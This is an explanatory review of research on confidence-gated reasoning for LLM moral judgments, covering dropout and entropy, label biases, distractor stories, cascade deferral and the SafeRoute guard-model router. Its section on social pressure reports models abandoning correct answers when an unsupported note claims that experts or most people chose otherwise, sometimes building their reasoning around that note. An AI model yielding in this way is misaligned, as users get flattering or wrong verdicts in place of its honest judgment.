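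Escalating a fixed share of each model's answers avoids that problem but leaves another. In the human survey, people strongly preferred to save more lives but were divided over whether the car should swerve. In one of the swerving scenarios, two female athletes are in each lane, so the only difference is whether the car stays on course. A gate meant to find contested cases should pick far more scenarios like this than scenarios with one death on one side and three on the other. Most models had similar confidence in both kinds, so the gate would probably pick about as many of each.

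These are averages over many scenarios, so confidence might still separate easy from hard cases within a dimension. The human figures also show how people's answers were split, not how sure each person was.

### Entropy across a set of scenarios

Kwon and colleagues went on to ask how a model's uncertainty is distributed over many scenarios. Let p now be the probability of "1" in one scenario, H the binary entropy in bits, and E the average over all scenarios. They use three quantities:

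total entropy = H(E[p])

conditional entropy = E[H(p)]

mutual information = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)]

The same formula also splits an ensemble's uncertainty about one case, but here it averages over scenarios instead of models. Two scenarios are enough to show how it works.

| Probability of "1" in the two scenarios | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
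| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model is completely unsure both times, and knowing the scenario doesn't help predict its answer. In the second, it is certain both times, and its answer depends entirely on the scenario. In the last row, it answers "1" whatever the scenario.

Conditional entropy matches the everyday idea of being unsure, because it averages the uncertainty in each answer. Total entropy depends only on how evenly the answers divide between "1" and "2" overall. If the groups are randomly assigned to the two cases, a model that chooses based on content should answer "1" about half the time, so low total entropy suggests a bias towards one of the numbers.

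### What dropout did to the models' choices

Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less certain by applying *dropout* to their *attention* weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. Dropout sets a random share of these weights to zero. Developers normally use it during training, but the researchers used it while the models were answering, at rates of 5% and 10%.

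To see whether this brought the models' choices closer to people's, they used another 10,000 scenarios that mixed the nine dimensions. For each dimension, they estimated how much an attribute, such as being young instead of old, changed the chance of being spared. The alignment score is the distance between a model's nine estimates and people's, √Σ(human − model)², so lower is better. A model that differed from people by 0.4 on every dimension would score 1.2.

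With 10% dropout, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. The average fell from 1.30 to 1.16. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions, as well as Llama 3 70B, which ended up closest to people.

| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance with 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.660 | 1.163 |
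| Qwen3-8B | 1.796 | 1.335 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.686 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.303 | 1.339 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 1.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.291 |

The improvement is in agreement with human preferences, so it doesn't show that the models gave better moral answers. For example, people in the original survey preferred to spare the physically fit, and a model scores better for sharing that preference. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether matching people should be the aim. They also note that dropout worsened alignment on some dimensions, including age and species, and can make a model's choices more erratic.

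### Less sure, or less biased towards a number?

Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to "a reduction in model overconfidence", but their entropy figures are hard to reconcile with that. Total entropy and mutual information both rose significantly with dropout, while conditional entropy barely changed (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). On average, the model was about as confident in each individual answer as before.

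An invented model with ten scenarios shows what one would expect to see under each explanation.

| | Probability of "1" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dropout | 0.9 in nine scenarios, 0.1 in one | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Each answer less sure | 0.7 in nine, 0.3 in one | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Less bias towards "1" | 0.9 in five, 0.1 in five | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

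If dropout had made the model less confident in each answer, conditional entropy would have risen. In the bottom row, as in the paper, it stays the same while the other two quantities rise. The model is exactly as confident in every answer as it was at the start, and the only change is that it no longer tends to choose "1". A confidence gate would therefore escalate the same number of cases before and after.

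In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found independent evidence that number biases can distort this kind of test. They examined the prompts on which Kwon and colleagues based theirs and found that the program generating the scenarios had spread the attributes unevenly over the two labels. If the elderly group dies in Case 1 in 70% of the scenarios, for example, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 70% of the time and seem to value youth, even though its answers don't depend on who is in each group.

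Oh and Demberg reproduced the published preferences of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, almost exactly, then changed only the labels on the two options. When "Case 2" came before "Case 1", the model strongly favoured "Case 1" regardless of its content. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed. With a balanced set of scenarios, some of the models they tested had no significant preference on several dimensions.

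Llama 2 is an extreme case, though. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) swapped the order of the two choices in similar dilemmas, and most of the models it tested gave the same answer nearly every time. Kwon and colleagues also repeated their test with the labels "Option A" and "Option B" and report that the gains largely remained, although for Llama 3.2 3B the gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. New labels alone can't rule out a bias, since a model may favour "A" instead of "1". Swapping the contents of the two options as well would be a better check.

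The number-bias explanation doesn't fully account for one result. The models whose mutual information rose most tended to gain most in alignment, but the change in total entropy had no significant association with the gain. If a weaker number bias fully explained the gains, the change in total entropy should have predicted them too. This result doesn't support the overconfidence explanation either, because for a given total entropy, mutual information is higher when individual answers are more certain.

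Some of the rise in mutual information may also be noise. Suppose dropout gives "1" a probability of 0.9 on one run of a scenario and 0.1 on another. If the two runs counted as separate scenarios, their mutual information would be 0.53, although the moral facts were identical. Running each scenario many times and averaging the probabilities before computing the entropies would remove most of this noise.

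Noise could also improve the alignment score. A model that chose at random would have nine preferences of zero, so its distance from human preferences would depend only on how strong those preferences are. Any model that starts further away than that could get closer just by becoming more random. But noise can't explain every change, because Qwen3-8B went from favouring fewer survivors to favouring more, and random choices would weaken a preference without reversing it.

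In a small blind test of Qwen3-1.7B, three people answered 100 of the questions, and dropout reduced the model's mean squared error against their average choices from 0.369 to 0.263. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of at most 0.25. That comparison is somewhat unfair if the researchers counted the model's answers as all-or-nothing choices, but it suggests that the improved model still predicted these people's choices poorly.

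Mutual information can't be used as a gate because Kwon and colleagues define it over a whole set of scenarios. It can help an engineer choose or diagnose a model, but it can't be calculated for the single dilemma a user has just typed. For one dilemma, only the entropy of the answer is available, and dropout left average entropy almost unchanged. A related quantity does work for single answers. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) switch off random parts of the attention mechanism many times and measure how much the predictions for one answer differ, but they tested this only on factual questions.

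### Confident answers under social pressure

If a model's confidence reflected how strong its grounds are, its confident answers should be hard to overturn. Suppose its confidence of 0.95 in one of two options is a real estimate of the probability that it is right. The odds are then 19 to 1 in its favour, so it should switch on expert advice only if experts are more than 19 times as likely to endorse the other option when that option is right as when it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.60, they need only be more than 1.5 times as likely.

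In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how easily nine models change their answers. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, and none of the nine is among today's strongest. The test used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, a benchmark with labelled answers. Each question had two options, A and B. Each model answered once without pressure and then again with a short note above the question. Some notes claimed that leading experts had endorsed an option, and others that most respondents had chosen it. The notes came in three strengths and gave no reasons. Across three prompt styles, the test produced 972,000 responses.

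An answer counts as right here if it matches the benchmark's label. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons when a note points to the wrong option. The *beneficial compliance rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when a note points to the right one. Kim and Flanigan divide the beneficial rate by the harmful rate and call the result *compliance asymmetry*. A value above 1 means that the model follows good advice more often than bad advice.

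With the strongest notes, the harmful rate averaged 31.8% on factual questions and 37.1% on moral ones, while the beneficial rate averaged 40.2% and 36.8%. Compliance asymmetry averaged 1.58 across the models on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. GPT-4o resisted best on factual questions, abandoning 6.4% of its right answers and correcting 20.9% of its wrong ones. On moral questions its two rates were much closer, at 13.1% and 15.3%.

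Sorting the initially right answers by confidence, measured as the token probability of the chosen option, gives the most important result for a gate.

| Confidence before the note | Factual answers abandoned | Moral answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Higher confidence went with firmer answers on factual questions, as it should, but not on moral questions, where the least confident answers were the hardest to change. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the bottom row's moral answers, although an unsupported note could reverse about two in five of them.

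Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory. It covers seven of the nine models, because token probabilities were unavailable for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Those two had the lowest harmful rates on factual questions and were among the three lowest on moral ones, so the table overrepresents models that are easy to sway. The table also pools all the answers, so one or two confident but compliant models could account for much of the bottom row. A model-by-model test of the difference between moral and factual answers above 0.9 used only six models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

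### Right answers at the rate of a coin toss

A more basic problem is that the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, no better than a coin toss. Scores ranged from 47.9% to 53.4%, and even GPT-4o scored 48.6%. The models averaged 69.1% on factual questions.

This nearly guarantees a compliance asymmetry close to 1. In both the harmful and the beneficial test, the note contradicts the model's first answer, and the only difference is whether the benchmark's label agrees with that answer. If the label agrees half the time, as it would by chance, the division into "right" and "wrong" answers is close to arbitrary. Models will then abandon both at about the same rate, even if they can tell good moral advice from bad. The researchers repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven models had given the same first answer, and the moral ratio was again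 close to 1 (0.94), but agreement between models doesn't show that the labels were a fair test.

Kim and Flanigan suggest that models lack a stable reference point for moral questions, unlike factual ones. They may be right, but accuracy of about 50% is surprising when other models choose the better action almost every time in the clear cases of MoralChoice. Some ETHICS items may have become unclear when the researchers turned them into two-way choices. Another possible cause is a habit of picking one letter. Each letter was correct half the time, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%, and its high confidence in "A" would not reflect a moral judgment, much as the number biases in the Moral Machine tests did not.

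The abandonment rates in the last table depend less on the labels than the ratio does, because a confident answer is unstable if an unsupported note can reverse it, whether or not its label is right. Changing an answer after hearing from experts can also be reasonable, but it is harder to justify that confidence predicts resistance to the same notes on factual questions and not on moral ones.

### Stories that have nothing to do with the case

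In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used text that, unlike expert opinion, is irrelevant to the moral question. They placed each of 30 short stories from a psychological database (ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant) before a moral scenario, joined by the word "Later". In one neutral story you untangle your hair after a party, and in an unpleasant one a drunk stranger grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

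The table shows the average probability of the better action in clear cases from MoralChoice.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |

All four models looked secure without a story. Llama 3.2 3B fell by about 30 percentage points after the unpleasant stories. Neutral stories produced a fall two-thirds as large, so the extra text affected this model more than its mood did. Only the unpleasant stories affected Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, which suggests that a stronger model's confidence in clear cases may be fairly robust. However, its small average chance of choosing the worse action still rose about sevenfold.

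Length and format also matter. On long dilemmas from an online forum, Qwen3-4B became much more lenient when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a story. Its average probability of clearing the post's author of blame rose from 47% to between 73% and 79%, with only small differences between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories.

A confidence gate would catch these changes only where the model became unsure. The published averages don't show whether Llama 3.2 3B became unsure or whether it confidently chose the worse action in about a third of the cases.

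An engineer could also use irrelevant stories in the same way as rewordings, and escalate a case if adding one changes the verdict.

### When reasoning passes the pressure on

Reasoning before answering had opposite effects in the two studies. Under social pressure, one or two sentences of reasoning raised the average harmful rate on moral questions from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the beneficial rate rose about as much, from 36.8% to 51.0%. Much of the increase in the harmful rate came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which went from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without it, the average rises only from about 40% to 46%. Three of the nine models became less compliant, but GPT-4o's harmful rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1%. In a smaller test with expert endorsements, where GPT-4o could reason at any length, it abandoned 56.0% of its correct moral answers.

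Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had followed a misleading note. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the note had affected the argument itself. One model reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted at work, and concluded that it was morally acceptable, as the note had claimed. On factual questions, the final answer more often contradicted reasoning that had reached the right conclusion (34.8% of cases, compared with 16.0% for moral questions).

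Telling the models to judge independently of outside opinion reduced the rate of harmful changes more, to 16.3%. It also reduced the rate of beneficial ones to 17.2%, so it prevented about as many corrections as mistakes.

Reasoning reduced the effect of irrelevant stories. Shaw and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 50 clear scenarios. Unpleasant stories lowered the average probability of the better action by 7.4 percentage points without reasoning and by only 1.2 points with it. The test covered one small model and few scenarios, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A story about a drunk stranger gives no reason to prefer either action, so the model can leave it out of its argument. A note that experts chose option B looks like a reason for B, and the model may build its argument around it.

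However, the reasoning sometimes used the story. In one case, Qwen3-4B generated reasoning about whether an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used this as a clue to what the user would probably do.

If a gate's second step gets the same prompt as the first, it gets the same notes and stories. Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting a prompt down to the core facts before asking for a decision. A gate could do this whenever it escalates, so that deliberation starts from a cleaner description. But someone or something would have to choose those facts, and in a contested case people may disagree about which ones are core.

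## Confidence-gated chain of thought: does low confidence pick the right cases?

Reasoning corrects some verdicts and worsens others, so a gate needs to escalate the cases that reasoning will improve. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how well low confidence identifies these cases. They used the rule introduced at the start, in which the same model answers again with reasoning when its confidence falls below a cut-off.

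The study compared four confidence signals: perplexity, margin, P(True) and verbalized confidence. It tested them on questions from seven datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. All three models let the user control how much they reason.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1,221 |
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no questions that combine several facts | 2,290 |
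| MMLU-redux | exam questions in many subjects | 3,000 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 1,319 |
| GPQA | advanced science | 448 |
| LSAT-AGI | US law school admission test | 1,009 |
| MuSR | puzzles told as short stories | 756 |

None of the seven tests moral judgment.

### The best signal differed by model

When the cut-off was set after all the confidence scores were known, the best signals let GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B reason 30 to 40% less often and still match the accuracy of reasoning every time. For Qwen3-8B, no signal beat random selection at every budget.

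Margin and perplexity worked best for GPT-OSS-20B, while P(True) and verbalized confidence often did worse than random selection. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best signal. Margin and perplexity beat random selection on that model only when the gate escalated few questions, because most of their scores fell in a narrow range. A signal chosen for one model could therefore do worse than random selection on the other.

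In a more realistic test, the researchers used a tenth of the questions to choose each cut-off, aiming to stay within one percentage point of constant reasoning. They then applied the cut-off to the remaining questions. The table shows the best signal for each model. The values in the last column come from applying their formula for a random gate to the published averages.

| Model and signal | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with constant reasoning | Share escalated | Accuracy with the gate | Random gate, same share |
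|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 54.1% | 79.9% | 68% | 79.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 67.8% | 83.8% | 74% | 82.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 57.8% | 79.1% | 91% | 78.4% | 77.1% |

The gate's advantage over chance was therefore about 7 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 3 for Qwen3-32B and 1 for Qwen3-8B. Verbalized confidence was useless here, because preserving accuracy meant using chain of thought on about 99% or more of the questions for every model.

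The savings in computation were also smaller than the shares of questions skipped. GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens that reasoning adds, presumably because the questions it answers confidently also need the least reasoning.

Token savings depended heavily on the subject. On MMLU-redux, StrategyQA and MuSR, the two larger models could match the results of reasoning on every question with 30 to 50% fewer tokens. Little could be saved on school mathematics, because the direct answers were wrong so often that most questions needed reasoning. On GPQA, a perfect gate would have saved more, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Moral questions may be closer to commonsense questions than to mathematics, since models' fast answers to clear cases are usually right, but this is a guess.

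Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, found similar instability in DeepSeek reasoning models. To get a quick answer, they gave the model a fake finished thought in place of its own reasoning. They then compared asking the model to judge for itself with using signals computed from its token probabilities or internal activity.

On a set of hard science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 19.2% of the time without reasoning and 47.5% with it. A gate based on stated confidence skipped reasoning on about 55% of the questions and scored 29.3%, which is worse than the roughly 32% expected from skipping the same share at random. A gate based on the entropy of a trial answer skipped about 27% and scored 48.0%, compared with about 40% for a random gate. But on a mathematics set, with a smaller model, the same entropy signal was only half a percentage point better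 than random.

### Errors that reasoning doesn't repair

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also sorted the questions by what the gate did with them. Out of every 100 questions put to GPT-OSS-20B:

- 27 got a correct direct answer, which the gate let stand.
- 30 got a wrong direct answer, which reasoning corrected.
- 27 went to reasoning although the direct answer was already right.
- 1 got a wrong direct answer that reasoning would have corrected, but the gate let it stand.
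- 15 came out wrong either way.

Unnecessary reasoning was the largest group for the two Qwen models, at 44% and 51% of all questions. In one example, the question was where you would put a glass after drinking from it. The direct answer, "dishwasher", was correct, but P(True) was only 0.59, so the gate triggered reasoning, which led to the same answer.

The last group in the list matters most for the theory. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-OSS-20B got about 46 wrong when answering directly, and it still got 15 of those wrong with reasoning. The oracle in this study escalates every wrong direct answer to reasoning, so even with perfect error detection, about a third of escalations don't correct the answer.

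Reasoning also changed some right answers to wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, the oracle scored 85.0% and reasoning on every question scored 79.9%. The gap of about 5 questions in every 100 comes from right answers that the oracle kept and reasoning changed.

### The best rule compares two chances of being right

A gate should therefore predict how much deliberation will help, rather than whether the fast answer is wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible deferral rule for a *cascade*, in which a model that uses little compute passes some inputs to one that uses more.

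Let p_fast be the chance that the fast answer to a case is right, and p_slow the chance that the answer after deliberation is right. Let c be the average number of errors that one deliberation must prevent to be worthwhile. If c is 0.05, 20 deliberations must prevent at least one error between them.

If the fast answer stands, the expected loss is 1 − p_fast. If the gate escalates, the expected loss is 1 − p_slow + c. Escalating is better when the second figure is smaller, which means when

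p_slow − p_fast > c.

Limiting the number of escalations leads to the same rule, with the limit determining c. The gate escalates cases in order of expected gain, largest first, until it reaches the limit or the expected gain falls below c.

A confidence gate uses only an estimate of p_fast. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this is enough if ranking cases by p_fast puts them in the same order as ranking them by p_fast − p_slow. The two orders match, for instance, when deliberation is equally reliable on every case. If p_slow is always 0.95, the gain from deliberating is 0.95 − p_fast, so the least confident cases gain the most.

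It also holds under the assumption behind the worked example at the start, where deliberation repaired a fixed share r of wrong answers and spoiled a fixed share s of right ones. The gain is then

(1 − p_fast) × r − p_fast × s = r − p_fast × (r + s),

which falls steadily as confidence rises. The averages for GPT-OSS-20B give an r of about 0.67 and an s of about 0.09. With those rates, reasoning would do more harm than good on any answer with more than an 88% chance of being right, even if it cost nothing. But real repair rates vary from case to case, and the confidence gate has no information about that variation.

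### Two dilemmas with the same confidence

A woman has been driving her flatmate's car to work for a month while the flatmate is abroad. The flatmate had said she could take it "in an emergency". The woman mentions this condition halfway through a long message about how carefully she looks after the car, and asks whether she has done anything wrong. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.60 in its fast answer both to this case and to the case of the son who keeps his mother's terminal diagnosis from her.

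In an example with invented figures, there are 100 cases of each type, and a verdict counts as right if a randomly chosen, well-informed person agrees with it. In the cases like the car, nearly everyone who reads carefully reaches the same verdict, but the model misses the decisive detail 40% of the time when it answers fast. When it reasons through the message line by line, it usually finds that detail. In the cases like the diagnosis, people split 60 to 40 and the model's fast answer already matches the majority's, so longer reasoning can't raise its accuracy above 60%.

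| 100 cases like | Right at once | Right after deliberation | Gain per case | Best decision if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The borrowed car | 60 | 95 | 0.35 | escalate |
| The hidden diagnosis | 60 | 60 | 0 | let the answer stand |

If only 100 cases can be escalated, the best rule sends all the car cases to deliberation and gains 35 correct verdicts. A confidence gate doesn't separate the two groups, so on average it picks 50 of each and gains 17 or 18. If the model's confidence on the diagnosis cases were slightly lower, at 0.58, the gate would escalate only those cases and gain nothing.

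The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so recalibrating it wouldn't help. The missing information is about the second step.

### Where low confidence misleads

Jitkrittum and colleagues use image classifiers to demonstrate three conditions under which confidence can be a poor substitute for the best rule. Moral cases can meet all three conditions.

The second model may be a specialist. In one experiment, a general image classifier passed its least confident cases to a larger network trained on every available dog picture but few others. Many of those cases were pictures the larger network was bad at recognizing. Rules that accounted for the larger network's strengths sent it mostly dogs and did better.

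Written-out moral reasoning may also help only with some kinds of cases. It can help a model find a detail in a message or check an action against a stated rule, but it can't supply a fact that the user left out. It may be worse than the fast answer when the prompt contains a misleading endorsement, as it was on average in Kim and Flanigan's tests. Low confidence doesn't distinguish the cases that reasoning handles well from the ones it doesn't.

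The gate also relies on reasoning improving moral verdicts overall, and the evidence for that is limited. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) reported a gain of 9 to 16% on one set of moral questions when an older model worked through counterfactuals. *MoReBench* (2025) found that the content of the reasoning can change the action a model chooses, which could make the verdict better or worse.

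The second condition is *label noise*. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, so neither network could do better than chance on them. The first network was unsure about those images, so the confidence gate kept escalating them to the second, which did no better.

The closest moral equivalent is a contested dilemma. Human disagreement is far from random, but an answer key based on one annotator or a narrow majority still depends heavily on chance, which neither step can predict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The more a model's verdict varied across repeated runs, the more often it changed when the post was reworded (correlations between 0.37 and 0.71). These changes were concentrated in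 ambiguous cases, especially those where the model blamed nobody.

This is good evidence that disagreement between samples detects fragile verdicts, but not that deliberation makes them more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that explicit deliberation brought only limited gains in stability, so a gate might replace one fragile verdict with another.

The third condition is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two networks on 500 images for each common category and 50 for each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of both. The larger network did better on the rare categories, but the smaller one's confidence didn't indicate where the larger one would do better. A moral counterpart could be family obligations that English-language text seldom describes, if a larger model handles them better.

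With moral questions, even a change in how someone tells the story can be a shift. In the forum study, small edits such as changing an irrelevant detail altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeated runs did. Retelling the post from another point of view, without the forum's own conventions, altered 24.3%. Changes to the instructions had an even larger effect, and verdicts under differently structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. An engineer who set a cut-off on forum posts and then used it in a chat product would be changing both the storytelling and the instructions. The study measured verdicts, though, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the cut-off would be.

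### Learning the gain from examples

Jitkrittum and colleagues suggest estimating the gain directly. They run both models on a set of labelled examples and score each example +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. They then train a small network to predict that score from the first model's probabilities, and the gate passes a case to the second model when the predicted score exceeds c. For new cases, this prediction doesn't require running the second model.

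Learned rules of this kind beat plain confidence under all three conditions. But they had little or no advantage when the second model was good at everything, and one overfitted badly when the second model's strengths were hard to predict.

A choice between "wrong" and "acceptable" also gives a learned rule only one independent number to use, whereas an image classifier with 100 categories gives it 100 probabilities, which can hint at what is in the picture. The rule could use that one number to skip cases with very low confidence, or to treat "wrong" differently from "acceptable". But if the car case and the diagnosis case got the same verdict with a confidence of 0.60, the rule could not tell them apart without other information, such as the text of the dilemma.

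In Bailo's Doom preprint, the fast model and the escalation rate were chosen on half of the games and tested on the other half. Confidence-gated escalation gained 13 percentage points over random escalation, or 8 when the answer options were shuffled. Gains tracked AUROC rather than calibration.

However, a gate can lower accuracy even when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. One fast model that had trained on the game was right 86% of the time, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.86. The slower reasoning model was right only 69% of the time. Sending the fast model's least confident 30% of decisions to the slower model beat random escalation by 3 points, but it lowered overall accuracy to 84% because the fast model's low-confidence answers were still better on average than the slower model's replacements.

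### Why confidence can rise during reasoning

The gates described so far measure confidence before the model reasons. A system might also measure it afterwards, for example to decide whether a person should check the result. *The Cost of Reasoning*, the study of models that also read images, explains why token probabilities can be misleading after reasoning.

Once a model's reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final answer is easy to predict because it only has to repeat that conclusion. The paper calls this *implicit answer conditioning*. In one example, a model wrongly concluded that a length was 3 inches instead of 2. Its confidence in "3" rose during the reasoning and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

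The doubt has moved from the answer to the reasoning. The probability of an answer, taken over all the reasoning r that the model might write, is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r).

Suppose 60% of the arguments a model might write about the son and his mother condemn him and 40% excuse him. After each argument, the matching verdict has a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "wrong" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but the token probability after a single argument is 0.99 for whichever verdict that argument supports. Sampling several arguments and comparing their verdicts would reveal the split.

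The experiments fit this account. On mathematics questions about images, prompting one model to reason raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but made answer probability worse at ranking its answers. The ranking score for probability (0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect one) fell from 0.432 to 0.219, while the score for agreement between ten samples rose from 0.345 to 0.684. When the same model identified pet breeds, however, reasoning lowered the ranking score for agreement from 0.525 to 0.264.

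To test the explanation, the researchers took 3,900 pieces of reasoning that contained the model's final answer. They blanked out every mention of that answer in the reasoning, kept the final answer fixed, and measured its probability again. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

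This evidence comes from image questions with known answers, but the mechanism should also apply to a moral argument that ends "so he was wrong". *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) gave four models 100 everyday dilemmas. Depending on the model, up to 72% of the written reasoning settled on an action without mentioning an unknown or expressing doubt. A prompt that required a section on uncertainty before the decision cut this to between 1% and 24%. But a model can mention an unknown without giving it weight, so the prompt doesn't necessarily make the model's final confidence more accurate.

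Probes like the one Xi and colleagues trained are less exposed to this problem, because they learn from labelled right and wrong answers.

### The missing test on moral judgments

Two searches of arXiv, where most preprints in this field appear, found no experiment that uses a model's confidence to decide when it should reason about a moral question. The searches were too limited to rule one out.

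The closest study they found compares models' answers with and without reasoning, but doesn't use confidence to decide when a model reasons. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning off (or, for one model, at its minimum) and then on. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict.

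| Model | Verdicts changed by reasoning | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

If reasoning changes nine verdicts in 100, even a perfect gate can't raise accuracy by more than nine points. In the tests of GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, reasoning changed whether the answer was correct on about 36 questions in 100. Some of the changed moral verdicts may also be due to chance, because a model's three answers in the same mode disagreed on up to seven scenarios.

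The scenarios were mostly easy for the models, and all five agreed on 79 of them without reasoning. On the other 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten when the models reasoned. This hints that disagreement between models might pick out cases where reasoning makes a difference. But Madur selected those 21 because the models disagreed on them without reasoning, so some of the increase would probably appear on a second attempt even without reasoning. The result also isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. And because the study has no answer key, it can't show whether closer agreement meant better verdicts.

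Madur asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 with every verdict and released the responses, so anyone could check whether the verdicts that changed were the ones with low ratings. The answer would be rough, because no model changed more than nine verdicts.

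## SafeRoute: model uncertainty against a trained router in safety filtering

In safety filtering, researchers have compared an uncertainty gate with a rule trained to predict when a second opinion will help. Companies that run chatbots often check messages with a *guard model*, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Small guard models respond quickly, but larger ones usually make fewer mistakes.

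*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines two of Meta's guard models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The small one judges every input, and a *router* decides whether to use the large one's verdict instead. The large model gives a quick verdict without writing out its reasoning. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game Hitman, and the chatbot suggests a closet or a dumpster. The small model labels the exchange harmful, while the large one correctly labels it safe.

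### What perfect routing would gain

One of the test sets, from a collection called WildGuardMix, has 1,407 safe exchanges and 282 harmful ones. A filter that let everything through would be right 83% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers use *F1* instead, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags):

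F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 messages are harmful, and a filter flags 120 messages, 70 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.58, its recall is 0.70 and its F1 is 0.64. F1 ranges from 0 for a filter that flags nothing to 1 for a perfect filter.

| Filter | F1 on WildGuardMix | Inputs sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.67 | 0% |
| Large model alone | 0.71 | 100% |
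| Oracle | 0.81 | 5% |

SafeRoute's oracle uses the large model only when the small one is wrong and the large one is right. (Lewis-Lim and colleagues' oracle escalated every wrong answer, whether or not the second step would correct it.) SafeRoute's oracle beats the large model alone because the large model gets some inputs wrong that the small one gets right. A real router can't copy the oracle because it doesn't know the correct label, but the result shows how much a router could gain by sending the right few inputs to the large model.

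### How the router learns

To train their router, Lee and colleagues ran both guard models on the WildGuardMix training examples. They gave an example the label 1 if the small model was wrong and the large one was right, and 0 otherwise. The label 0 therefore covers inputs where running the large model would only waste time and inputs where it would replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

Few examples had the label 1, so another model wrote seven paraphrases of each example, and the researchers labelled these the same way. The router is a small neural network that takes as input the small guard model's internal activity at the last token, which that model uses to compute its verdict. The small model produces this activity anyway, so the router adds little computation.

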